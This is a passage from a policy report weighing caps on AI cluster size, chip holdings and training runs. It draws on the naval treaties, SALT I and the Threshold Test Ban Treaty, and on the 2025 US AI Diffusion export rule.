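A cap on cluster size would burden users far less, because separate clusters can serve different users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that efficient inference needs from dozens to the low hundreds of closely linked chips. The 10,000-chip cap in *A Narrow Path* would therefore hardly affect inference, though a 16-chip cap could slow the largest models.

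To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. This sets a minimum time per token:

minimum time ≈ size of the parameters read ÷ (number of chips × memory speed per chip)

An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, and uses all of them for every token. Sixteen H100s need at least about 19 milliseconds to read the parameters for each token, so a user receives at most about 54 tokens a second. With 64 chips, the maximum is about 214. Real systems are slower because the chips also have to exchange data.

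Fifty-four tokens a second is faster than most people read, so a chatbot would still feel responsive. An agent generating a million tokens in sequence would take more than five hours instead of about 80 minutes. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes a single request faster. But when the chips serve many users at once, the requests together still use most of the parameters.

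Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, so this model would leave only 280 GB for the conversations in progress. The chips could serve fewer users at a time, and each answer would cost more. A model with two trillion parameters would not fit at all without compression. The MIRI draft avoids these problems by allowing larger clusters at declared sites.

### National supercomputers

A cluster-size cap does the most damage to scientific computing. Several governments already own machines larger than the ceiling in *A Narrow Path*. The table converts their chips to H100-equivalents using peak speed on 16-bit numbers.

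| System | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Share of an 80,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 5,400 | 7% |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge, US | About 37,600 AMD MI250X | 15,000 | 18% |
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 | 30% |
| El Capitan, Livermore, US | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 44,000 | 55% |
| Solstice, Argonne, US (announced in 2025) | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 225,000 | 280% |

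The US Department of Energy is responsible for the three American systems, and JUPITER belongs to EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing programme. All but Isambard-AI exceed 10,000 H100-equivalents. Isambard-AI would need a licence under *A Narrow Path*, and every machine in the table is well above the levels at which Aguirre would require permission and MIRI would require monitoring. Frontier and El Capitan would use nearly three quarters of an American allowance of 80,000, leaving little more than a quarter for everything else, including companies and universities.

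These machines spend much of their time on simulations rather than training. In an atmospheric simulation, each chip calculates one region of the air and, at every step, exchanges values with the chips calculating neighbouring regions. The low-communication methods that let developers spread training across sites are hard to apply to simulations, because out-of-date values from a neighbouring region can make the result wrong. If engineers divided JUPITER into three permitted clusters, scientists could still run many smaller simulations, but the largest would no longer fit in any one cluster.

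Counting chips by their speed on 16-bit numbers also puts scientific supercomputers at a disadvantage. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, which the same chips process much more slowly, so a machine can use up a large part of a national allowance while giving scientists much less useful speed than its 16-bit rating suggests.

A run cap would not restrict simulations at all, although inspectors would still have to check that they were not disguised training runs.

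### Scientific models compared with the run caps

Most specialised scientific models are also small. The table gives the approximate training compute for five well-known ones. The first three figures are estimates based on the hardware and training time the developers reported, and assume the chips ran at 40 percent of peak speed. EvolutionaryScale published the ESM3 figure, and the Evo 2 figure is calculated from its 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion training tokens.

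| Model | Use | Training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0 | Simulating materials | 10^21 |
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicting protein structures | 3 × 10^21 |
| GraphCast | Forecasting weather | 9 × 10^21 |
| ESM3 | Designing proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Evo 2 | Analysing and designing DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 |

The materials, protein-structure and weather models all fall below 10^22 FLOP, so their developers would not need a permit under the MIRI draft. A team with 16 H100s could train GraphCast in about 16 days. ESM3 and Evo 2 would exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but both are well below 10^25, where *A Narrow Path* would begin to require licences.

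Many scientists also rely on general models to write code, read papers and plan experiments, and a run cap would limit how much those models improve. A chemist could still train specialised models under any of the proposed caps, but might not get the better general model that a larger run would have produced.

### Why defence ministries want chips

Some of the largest government supercomputers serve military purposes. El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons, which helps the United States maintain its arsenal without the explosive tests it stopped in 1992. The US military also uses AI to find objects in satellite and drone images, most prominently in its Maven programme. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a service that offers commercial AI models to about three million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors.

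Published plans point to much larger needs. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in data centres for US government agencies, including some for secret and top-secret work. It expected to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, enough to power roughly 1.3 million H100s. That would be about 16 times the example cap of 80,000, though part of the capacity is for civilian research.

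Most of these uses are inference or simulation, which a run cap would allow to continue. Adapting a model to military work can take fairly little training. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of an agency's files, for example, would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, far below MIRI's limit of 10^23 for further training of existing models. Inspections of its workloads would probably burden a ministry more than the cap itself.

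A ministry would also want more chips than it uses on an ordinary day. A war could suddenly give it far more images to analyse and networks to defend, and it might lose data centres to attack. It could not count on buying replacements quickly. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, although this later fell to weeks, according to Epoch AI. Classified work also needs chips in approved sites, so spare capacity at an ordinary cloud company may be of little immediate use.

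Commercial chips can still provide some reserve. The US Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to put its orders first, which could free civilian chips in an emergency. A run cap would leave the country's whole stock available for this. A low holdings cap would shrink the reserve, and each chip the ministry kept would leave one fewer for hospitals, companies and universities. The ministry described earlier, with 20,000 H100s, would take up a quarter of an allowance of 80,000.

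### Exempting laboratories and ministries

Negotiators could reduce these burdens by exempting certain facilities. A general exemption for national laboratories would let them keep running their simulations, but the same chips can train language models. At 40 percent of peak speed, JUPITER could perform 10^24 FLOP in 29 hours. Solstice, if completed as announced, could perform 10^27 FLOP in about four months. Exempting machines this large would therefore create a way around even the loosest proposed run cap, unless inspectors monitored them too.

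An exemption for particular kinds of model would be narrower. The MIRI draft allows exemptions for activities that its technical body considers safe, and a protein or weather model is fairly easy to recognise because its training data contain no ordinary text. But a specialised model can still be dangerous. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data because someone might use the model to design a pathogen. An inspector would have to judge the purpose of the data as well as its type. Exempting "scientific AI" in general would be harder to defend, since a language model trained on research papers could also help design better AI.

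Governments could also exempt the graphics cards in home computers, which would spare students and small research groups from registration. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer chips and ordinary processors from their analysis and leave open whether someone could use them for a violation. Pluralis-8B, trained mostly on consumer cards, shows that such hardware can already support runs above MIRI's permit threshold.

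### Allowing large holdings under monitoring

The MIRI draft instead lets states keep large stocks of chips under monitoring. This approach protects inference and science much better than a low holdings cap, but a state that withdrew could soon begin a large training run.

Monitoring creates a risk for users too. Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching off the chips as the fallback when inspectors cannot be sure that a site is complying. A hospital or weather service that had followed the rules could then lose computing time because of a faulty sensor. A ministry might worry that a rival would deliberately raise doubts about its compliance during a crisis. Essential services could keep a second site running, but that site would need its own chips and inspections.

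The same authors hope that better verification will make complete shutdowns unnecessary. If a device can confirm that a chip is doing permitted work, the owner can continue that work while inspectors investigate the rest of the site. Scher and colleagues expect more precise controls on the chips to allow more safe uses with fewer inspections, but they think inspectors will probably need continuous physical access at first.

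### Chips that can only run approved models

Chips built only for inference would let users keep much of today's service without giving states the same capacity to train new models. One version would run only code approved by an international authority. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the authority could certify the code for running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a particular Nvidia server.

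This would require manufacturers to mass-produce new chips or add secure companion chips to existing ones. The authority would also have to approve new models and major improvements to the software that runs them. The number of agents that a given amount of computing power can run has been growing by nearly 80 percent a year, so a six-month delay could noticeably reduce the service available to users. The arrangement would be especially awkward for scientific laboratories because researchers constantly rewrite their simulation programs.

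The owner could still use an approved model's outputs to train a new model on other chips. To prevent this, inspectors would have to track the outputs, which would bring back some of the intrusion that inference-only chips are supposed to avoid.

### Better models forgone

The main drawback of a run cap is that people would lose the benefits of models that nobody could train. Even the highest proposed cap, 10^27 FLOP, would probably rule out another run as large as today's biggest. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took half that amount, and the computation used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. On that trend, the largest runs would have passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025, though developers no longer publish enough information to confirm this.

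Customers clearly value recent improvements. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while demand for coding and agent products grew rapidly. Not all of that growth came from larger training runs, since better products and wider adoption also increase sales. The increase still gives some indication of how much revenue a cap could cost companies if it prevented another improvement of similar size. They would lose future growth more than present revenue, because existing models would remain in use.

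Developers could recover some of the lost benefit by using computation more efficiently. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, mainly because its developers selected training data more carefully. A government that wanted only to slow AI progress might welcome such gains.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful abilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think this is worthwhile because even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable to them. Someone who thought the risk was much smaller, or that inspections would do little to reduce it, could reasonably object to giving up years of possible medical and scientific progress.

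A holdings cap low enough to prevent large runs would impose much of the same burden. A state with 80,000 H100s would have to use almost all of them for a year to complete a 10^27 FLOP run. If it kept 60 percent of them for inference, science and defence, the run would take two and a half years.

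## What happened when treaties limited single weapons, totals, or both?

No treaty has yet limited AI chips or training runs, but governments have faced a similar choice with older weapons, and have limited the size of a single weapon, the total a state may have, or both. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both the size of each battleship and each navy's total, but for cruisers it limited only the size of each ship. The two approaches can therefore be compared across the same five navies. Two nuclear agreements of the 1970s resemble the AI proposals more closely in other ways. SALT I counted missile launchers but not the warheads on them. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the force of each test explosion, much as a run cap would limit each training run.

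### Both limits for battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan planned larger fleets than they wanted to pay for. The navy took 13 percent of US federal spending in 1921, according to *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982). In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three powers stop building battleships for ten years and scrap many of those they had. He offered to give up 30 American ships, half of them still under construction.

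The treaty that followed also covered France and Italy. Its text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The table shows its main limits and the cruiser totals that the 1930 London treaty added.

| Type of ship | Limit on each ship (1922) | National totals in tons (1922) | Change in 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | US and Britain 525,000 each; Japan 315,000; France and Italy 175,000 each | Building pause extended to 1936 |
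| Aircraft carriers above 10,000 tons | 27,000 tons (33,000 for two ships), 8-inch guns | US and Britain 135,000 each; Japan 81,000; France and Italy 60,000 each | Smaller carriers count too |
| Cruisers | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | None | US 323,500; Britain 339,000; Japan 208,850 |

Each country's battleship total was a multiple of 35,000 tons, the largest size permitted for a single ship. The totals allowed the United States and Britain 15 ships of that size each, Japan nine, and France and Italy five each. A navy could not build a bigger battleship than its rivals, or make up for the size limit by building more battleships.

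The totals were the hard part to negotiate. American admirals wanted a fleet twice the size of Japan's, while Japanese admirals wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage. Japan accepted 60 percent in return for a British and American promise not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, admitted that nobody had calculated the ratio from what each navy needed; it was easy to apply.

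The battleship limits worked well once in force. In 1982, Hall called the treaty the only one ever to have brought a major reduction in deployed weapons. The three largest navies kept close to their totals until the treaty system broke down in the mid-1930s. Compliance was cheap because the totals were well below the size of existing fleets and the pause in building meant nobody had to spend money to keep up.

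### Only a size limit for cruisers

Cruisers were faster and lighter than battleships, and navies used them to scout for the main fleet and protect merchant ships. Hughes wanted to extend the battleship ratios to them. Britain refused, arguing that the number it needed depended on the length of its trade routes and not on how many cruisers other navies had. France also demanded 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain would not limit the ships it used to hunt submarines while France built so many.

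Hughes then proposed to limit only the size of each cruiser and its guns, to 10,000 tons and 8 inches (Fanning 1994, *Peace and Disarmament*). The delegates accepted this with little debate. The limit did not rank the navies or require anyone to scrap a ship, and most navies still had more small warships from the war than they could use.

The 10,000-ton limit also suited at least one negotiator, the United States, whose naval planners had proposed ten cruisers of that size in 1920. It was slightly above the displacement of the largest recent cruisers, Britain's newest class, which reached 9,750 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns. Most cruisers of the time displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons.

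Navies soon treated the limit as the standard size. Hall writes that designers aimed for the most powerful ship that would fall outside the rules for battleships, and people called the result the "Washington" cruiser. American admirals wanted theirs to have 8-inch guns, a range of 10,000 miles and a top speed of up to 35 knots, and accepted thin armour to keep the ship within 10,000 tons.

At Geneva in 1927, Britain, the United States and Japan tried and failed to agree on further limits. Britain wanted 70 cruisers and a smaller maximum size. The United States had few bases in the Pacific, so it preferred fewer ships with a longer range. Hall judges that by 1929 the two countries were close to a cruiser-building race.

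The size limit was only one cause of this rivalry. With battleship construction halted, admirals would probably have put their money into the next-largest ship under any rules, and the Americans had wanted 10,000-ton cruisers before the conference met. But the limit gave every navy the same design to match, and the treaty did not restrict how many cruisers each could build.

A run cap of 10^27 FLOP would resemble the cruiser limit, because it is about twice the size of the largest run whose size is known and would not limit the number of runs. The MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP is more like the battleship limit. Under the treaty, Britain could keep the *Hood*, its existing 41,200-ton battlecruiser, but could not replace it with another ship of that size. Similarly, the MIRI draft would let people keep using models from larger runs but forbid new runs above the cap.

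### Adding cruiser totals in 1930

The London treaty closed the gap in the cruiser rules by setting totals for the three largest navies. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also divides cruisers by gun size. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Britain received a larger allowance of light cruisers, so it and the United States each got more of the type they preferred. France and Italy did not join this part of the treaty, so a clause let the other three exceed their totals if shipbuilding by a country outside it threatened them.

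The negotiators also closed a loophole for small aircraft carriers. The 1922 treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so a navy could build any number of smaller ones without counting them toward its carrier limit. Japan had laid down such a ship, the *Ryūjō*, in 1929. The new definition covered carriers of any size, so keeping the *Ryūjō* small no longer had any advantage, and Japan added a second hangar.

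When treaties set new limits, countries competed to build the most capable weapons those limits allowed. The London treaty exempted warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan designed torpedo boats just below that size and gave them nearly the armament of a destroyer. One of them capsized in 1934. Japan also built large "light" cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest the category allowed, and later replaced these with 8-inch guns. Owners could respond similarly to an agreement with a threshold of 16 H100s by fitting as much capability as possible into 15.

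The totals constrained Japan, which was close to its limits from the start, more than Britain and the United States, which stayed below their limits on small warships until about 1934. Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, describes how the US Navy treated its totals as a target. Within weeks of the signing, a congressman introduced a bill to build up to them, at a cost of more than $500 million. Congress did not act on it, and President Hoover opposed such spending, but his successor, Franklin Roosevelt, began a large building programme. A holdings cap set above a state's present stock could similarly give its chip buyers an argument for a larger budget.

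Other weapons developed outside the limits. The U.S. Navy notes that the 1922 treaty encouraged its members to turn unfinished battleships into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. In Hall's view, the most important naval advances of the period were in aircraft, radar and anti-submarine methods, none of which the treaties covered. By the Second World War aircraft could sink a battleship from beyond the range of its guns, so the treaties had placed their strictest limits on a type of ship that was losing its importance.

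### How much does a ship weigh?

Hall explains that warships suited arms control because they were hard to hide, slow to build and easy to compare. The treaties did not provide for inspections. Each government told the others when it had begun or finished a ship and reported its weight, length, width and draught (the depth of hull below the water). With these figures, a naval architect could make a rough check:

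weight in tons ≈ length × width × draught × fullness ÷ 35

The dimensions are in feet, and fullness is the share of a box with those dimensions that the hull would fill, about half for a cruiser. The draught was difficult to check from outside. The treaties also defined a ship's weight as its weight without fuel, so an observer who could read a passing cruiser's waterline would still have had to guess how much fuel it was carrying.

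Some governments exploited this. Hall reports that the ships in two classes of Japanese cruiser were declared at 10,000 tons each but displaced about 3,000 tons more. Across the eight ships in these classes, the excess came to about 24,000 tons, or 22 percent of Japan's later allowance for heavy cruisers. British officers discovered that Italy's *Gorizia* was also too heavy when it went into dry dock at Gibraltar in 1936 after an explosion on board.

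Other navies knew how many heavy cruisers Japan had, so they could easily check the limit of twelve even when they couldn't trust the tonnage. This is a good reason to count units as well as measure them. AI chips are easier to measure than ships in one respect, because an inspector can test one chip of each model and apply the result to the others. Training runs are more like ships' hulls, because an inspector has to rely on the owner's figures to measure them.

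### Japan's departure

Many Japanese officers resented the ratio from the beginning. According to the historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, Vice Admiral Katō Kanji declared in Washington that war with America had started that day. The 1930 treaty allowed Japan almost 70 percent as much tonnage as America in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi signed it over the navy's objections. A gunman shot him later that year, and he died of his wounds.

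Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. It then demanded an equal upper limit for the three largest navies. Britain and the United States refused, and Japan's delegates walked out of a second London conference in January 1936. Both sets of totals expired at the end of that year.

The United States, Britain and France then signed a treaty that limited only the size of ships. It kept battleships at 35,000 tons and reduced their guns to 14 inches, but allowed 16 inches if Japan did not accept the lower figure by April 1937, according to the copy in the National Library of New Zealand. Japan did not accept it. In 1938 the three countries raised the weight limit to 45,000 tons. By then Japan was building the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons.

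Size limits were thus easier to agree on than totals, both in 1922 and after the totals had collapsed, but they did not last long once a rival rejected them. Hall calls the ratio a disastrous mistake because it offended the Japanese public and isolated the politicians who favoured cooperation. Dingman gives more weight to wider changes. By 1936 governments saw fleets as measures of status and spending on warships as a remedy for the Depression. Japan's army had also seized Manchuria in 1931, for reasons that had little to do with ships, so Japan might well have rearmed even without the ratio. Still, unequal totals gave opponents of the treaty a simple grievance, and a cap on chip holdings would give its opponents the same one wherever governments already bargain over national shares of chips.

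### SALT I and the warheads nobody counted

In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks led the United States and the Soviet Union to sign an interim agreement, usually called SALT I. A separate treaty signed at the same time limited missile defences. The interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and limited those on submarines. A launcher is the underground silo or submarine tube from which a missile is fired. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction, so neither side had to admit inspectors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what they were used to check.

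The agreement did not cover missiles whose warheads could each strike a different target, which the United States had begun to deploy. Satellites could not see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. In 1970 the United States had proposed banning these missiles, with on-site inspections, but the Soviet Union rejected the inspections. It proposed instead to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up.

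The effect on the American side can be worked out from its two main programmes. By the late 1970s the United States had put missiles with three warheads in 550 silos and missiles with about ten in 496 submarine tubes:

550 × 3 + 496 × 10 ≈ 6,600 warheads

The older missiles could each attack only one target. Replacing them with missiles that could each attack several let 1,046 launchers threaten about 6,600 targets instead of 1,046, without breaking the agreement. The Soviet Union followed with its own multiple-target missiles, including 308 heavy missiles that could carry up to ten warheads each.

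A cap on the number of chips held would leave a similar gap, because holders could switch to faster chips. Better algorithms more closely resemble the extra warheads, because they would weaken even a cap on total computing speed and inspectors cannot detect them by examining the hardware.

SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979 but never ratified, offered a partial remedy. It counted every missile of a type as carrying multiple warheads if either side had ever tested that type with them, so inspectors did not have to look inside each missile. An AI agreement could similarly treat every chip capable of training as if it were being used for training. Owners who used their chips only for inference would then use up part of their allowance without doing any training.

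SALT I also caused a dispute over equality. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, about 1,600 on land against 1,054, because the United States was ahead in warheads and bombers. Launcher totals were a poor measure of strength, but they were easy to compare, and the US Congress responded to the gap by asking the president to seek equal levels in any later treaty.

### The 150-kiloton test limit

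The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the closest of these cases to a run cap. In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty did not cap the number of tests, though both countries promised to keep it to a minimum. The 150-kiloton limit was to take effect in March 1976, and the United States used the time before then to carry out several much larger tests. A run cap announced in advance would give developers the same incentive to finish large runs before it took effect.

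Other countries could detect large tests from the earthquake waves they produced, but estimating their size was harder. Seismologists used a relation of this form:

magnitude ≈ a + b × log10(yield in kilotons)

The value of b is around 0.75, while a depends on the rock beneath the test site. The hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves by roughly 0.35 magnitude units more than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test of 150 kilotons would therefore have estimated about 440 kilotons. American experts agreed that they had to correct for this but argued for years about the size of the correction.

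Even a correct formula left random error in the estimates. If a government tested repeatedly at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of its rival's estimates would exceed the limit. The two governments had agreed not to treat one or two slight, accidental breaches a year as violations, but the Reagan administration still accused the Soviet Union of probable violations in the 1980s. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, concluded that the estimates were consistent with Soviet compliance. The two methods of measuring a training run can give results that differ by a factor of two, so a run cap could produce similar disputes over runs close to the limit.

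The treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, partly because President Carter had set it aside to seek a complete ban on tests, and partly because the Reagan administration refused to proceed without better verification. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site. A new protocol then allowed on-site measurement of any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The method used a cable, placed near the explosive, that the shock wave crushed as it spread. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

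The 1990 protocol also defined what counted as one test. It treated explosions within a tenth of a second and within an area two kilometres across as a single test and added up their yields. That rule is simple because physical effects fade quickly with time and distance. Two training runs can be months and continents apart and still contribute to the same model, so a cap on individual runs needs a much more complicated definition.

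As far as outsiders could tell, both governments observed the 150-kiloton limit before it was ratified, but they kept testing. The United States held more than a dozen tests every year from 1980 to 1988 and continued to develop new warheads. The cap on each explosion ended the largest tests but did little to slow the arms race. A cap on individual training runs would likewise leave the number of runs unlimited.

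### Where the comparisons break down

Three cases can't establish a general rule, and all of them concern weapons that behave differently from computation. Ten ships of 3,500 tons can't do the work of one battleship, so limiting the size of each ship limited what a navy could do. With low-communication training, however, separate clusters can work on the same model, so the naval record makes a cluster-size cap look more effective than it would be.

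A single violation would be more serious under a limit on training runs than it was under the naval treaties. Japan gained one somewhat better ship when it built an overweight cruiser, whereas a developer that completed one forbidden training run could copy the model onto every chip it had. A nuclear test is also a poor comparison, because a factory must still build the weapon afterwards and because a test, unlike a training run, causes tremors that other countries can detect.

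Governments owned the navies and saved money by scrapping ships, whereas companies own most AI chips and would lose money under a low holdings cap. The 1922 treaty did restrict civilian ships, banning peacetime preparations to arm merchant vessels apart from strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. But a converted cargo ship still made a poor warship, while the owner of a suitable cluster can switch it from inference to training by loading different software.

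Naval technology also changed slowly compared with AI. Hall finds that a battleship, cruiser or submarine launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed 15 years earlier. The parties to the Washington treaty could therefore wait eight years before meeting to review its limits in light of new technology. If training efficiency tripled every year, a fixed cap on training runs would allow about 6,600 times as much effective compute after eight years as at the start.

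Withdrawal was also slow. The treaty required two years' notice, and the *Yamato* took four years to build after Japan's obligations ended. The example state could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. Even if an AI treaty required two years' notice, other governments would be relying on that state to keep its promise during that time.

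## What happened when the United States capped chips by country?

In the 1920s, each government had agreed to its navy's share. In January 2025, the United States tried to set national limits on AI chips by itself, through its export rules. It could limit chip sales to countries that had agreed to nothing because American companies design most AI chips, and the rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. These limits are probably the closest any government has come to a cap on chip holdings. The next administration dropped them after four months, two days before companies had to comply.

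### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, set the limits in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It published the rule in President Biden's last week in office. Anyone sending advanced AI chips to any country would need a licence or an exemption, and the terms depended on which of three groups the country belonged to.

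The first group consisted of the United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy unlimited chips for use there without a licence, but had to certify that they would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The most restricted group was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, where the bureau would normally refuse a licence. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, fell in between.

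For each country in the middle group, the bureau would normally approve licences until the total reached 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027, and would refuse them after that. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap works out as:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, gives the same figure. A government could double its country's cap by giving the United States suitable security assurances. Because the cap measured speed rather than the number of chips, a country buying the faster B200 would have reached it with about 22,000 chips.

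The cap was the same for every country in the group, regardless of population, so it allowed India one H100 for every 29,000 people and Malta one for every 11 people.

Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 50,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two months and a 10^27 FLOP run in about 19 months. The bureau wanted countries in the middle group to be able to train all but the most advanced models.

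### Chips that did not count towards the cap

A country could legally have had far more than 50,000 H100s. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The bureau counted only licensed chips, so these orders did not reduce the country's allowance. In principle, thirty buyers could have brought in another 51,000 H100s every year.

The larger exception was for data-centre companies that passed a security review and became "validated". Their chips did not count towards the host country's cap either, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Companies based in the first group could get one authorisation for data centres almost anywhere, but they could put no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside the first group and no more than 7 percent in any one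 country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

An American cloud company with a million H100s would have had to keep 500,000 in the United States. It could have put 250,000 in the middle group of countries, with at most 70,000 in any one country. Those 70,000 would have exceeded the country's own cap, and a second company of the same size could have added another 70,000.

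Other companies could apply for validation country by country, with a separate limit for each company in each country. The table converts the main limits into H100s.

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's orders in a year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap with security assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One nationally validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
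| The same, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

By 2027 a single validated company could have held more than six times the national cap in one country, enough chips for a 10^27 FLOP training run in three months. The rule therefore limited the chips held by owners whose security the United States had not checked, rather than a country's total. This was partly to push those owners to apply for validation.

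The bureau therefore counted chips by location if their owner was unvalidated and by company if their owner was validated, which is one way to decide whose allowance a chip counts against.

The limits for nationally validated companies would have risen eightfold in two years. The bureau tried to keep them about 12 months behind the clusters it expected developers of the most advanced models to need. Rising limits like these, and like the supercomputer limits of the 1990s, suit a country trying to stay ahead but not a treaty against dangerous models.

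### The control on model weights

The same rule also used the size of training runs to decide which models needed an export licence. The bureau required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, because a cap on chips would achieve little if a country that could not train an advanced model could import one. It would normally refuse licences for countries outside the first group, but companies based in the first group could still store such weights in most countries if they met security conditions.

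The control also applied to models that foreign companies trained on chips covered by US rules. A Polish company could have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP without breaking the rule, but would have needed a licence to send the weights abroad. The rule restricted where models from large training runs could be sent, but did not prohibit runs of any size.

The bureau called training computation a reasonable proxy for what a model can do and promised to consider better measures if they appeared. It chose 10^26 FLOP because smaller models were already available around the world, and government experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities considerably easier. The count included later fine-tuning but excluded the collection and preparation of training data, so it might have missed the computation used to generate synthetic data, which can far exceed that of the training run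 itself.

The bureau exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models less capable than the best open-weight one. The threshold for control would therefore have risen as open-weight models improved.

The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, so people in a capped country could still have used the most advanced American models as customers. This made the cap much less of a burden than if the country had needed its own chips for every request.

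### The case for the rule

The bureau's main concern was that chips and weights would reach China. Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and a worldwide licence requirement would show the government who was buying chips and where the chips went. The bureau also wanted time to study each generation of models before other countries could host or train them. It argued that other countries should still get many chips, since their companies might find uses for AI that American companies would not.

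Harithas (2025), in an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the result as an attempt to balance several competing aims in one formula, which helps explain its complexity. A simple national cap would have been easier to understand, but it would have stopped American cloud companies from building large data centres in most of the world.

The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule in comments to the bureau in April 2025 and asked for a lower limit on orders allowed without a licence. It argued that smuggling was a real problem and that American developers' advantage in computing power was worth protecting. Anthropic itself would have benefited, because the rule would have restricted some of its foreign competitors.

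### Objections from capped countries and American companies

The middle group included 17 of the European Union's 27 members, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Members of the Parliament objected that the rule divided the EU's single market into tiers. The European Commission had already protested on the day the United States announced the rule. Its *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all EU members should be able to buy chips without limits.

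Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania objected to their exclusion from the first group. In the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, the ministers warned of artificial divisions in the single market and damage to their national AI industries. The size of the cap was probably a smaller problem for them. Estonia has about 1.4 million people, and 50,000 H100s would have twice the capacity of JUPITER, the German supercomputer described earlier. The three countries are also close military allies of the United States, which had placed them in the same group as countries with no such ties.

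Larger countries could have reached the cap. The Polish Institute of International Affairs warned in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that the rule might hinder Poland's digital strategy and force capped countries to import the most advanced models. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the rule could derail plans to train models on European supercomputers. The European Commission soon announced plans for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A gigafactory in Poland would have exceeded the national cap unless its owner became validated.

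American companies objected to losing sales. Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", Clarke reports in *Europe joins protests against Bidens’ AI chip sales restrictions*. Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, warned that it would hand much of the world market to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to remove the quantity caps but keep the security standards. He also argued that countries unsure of getting enough American chips would look to China instead.

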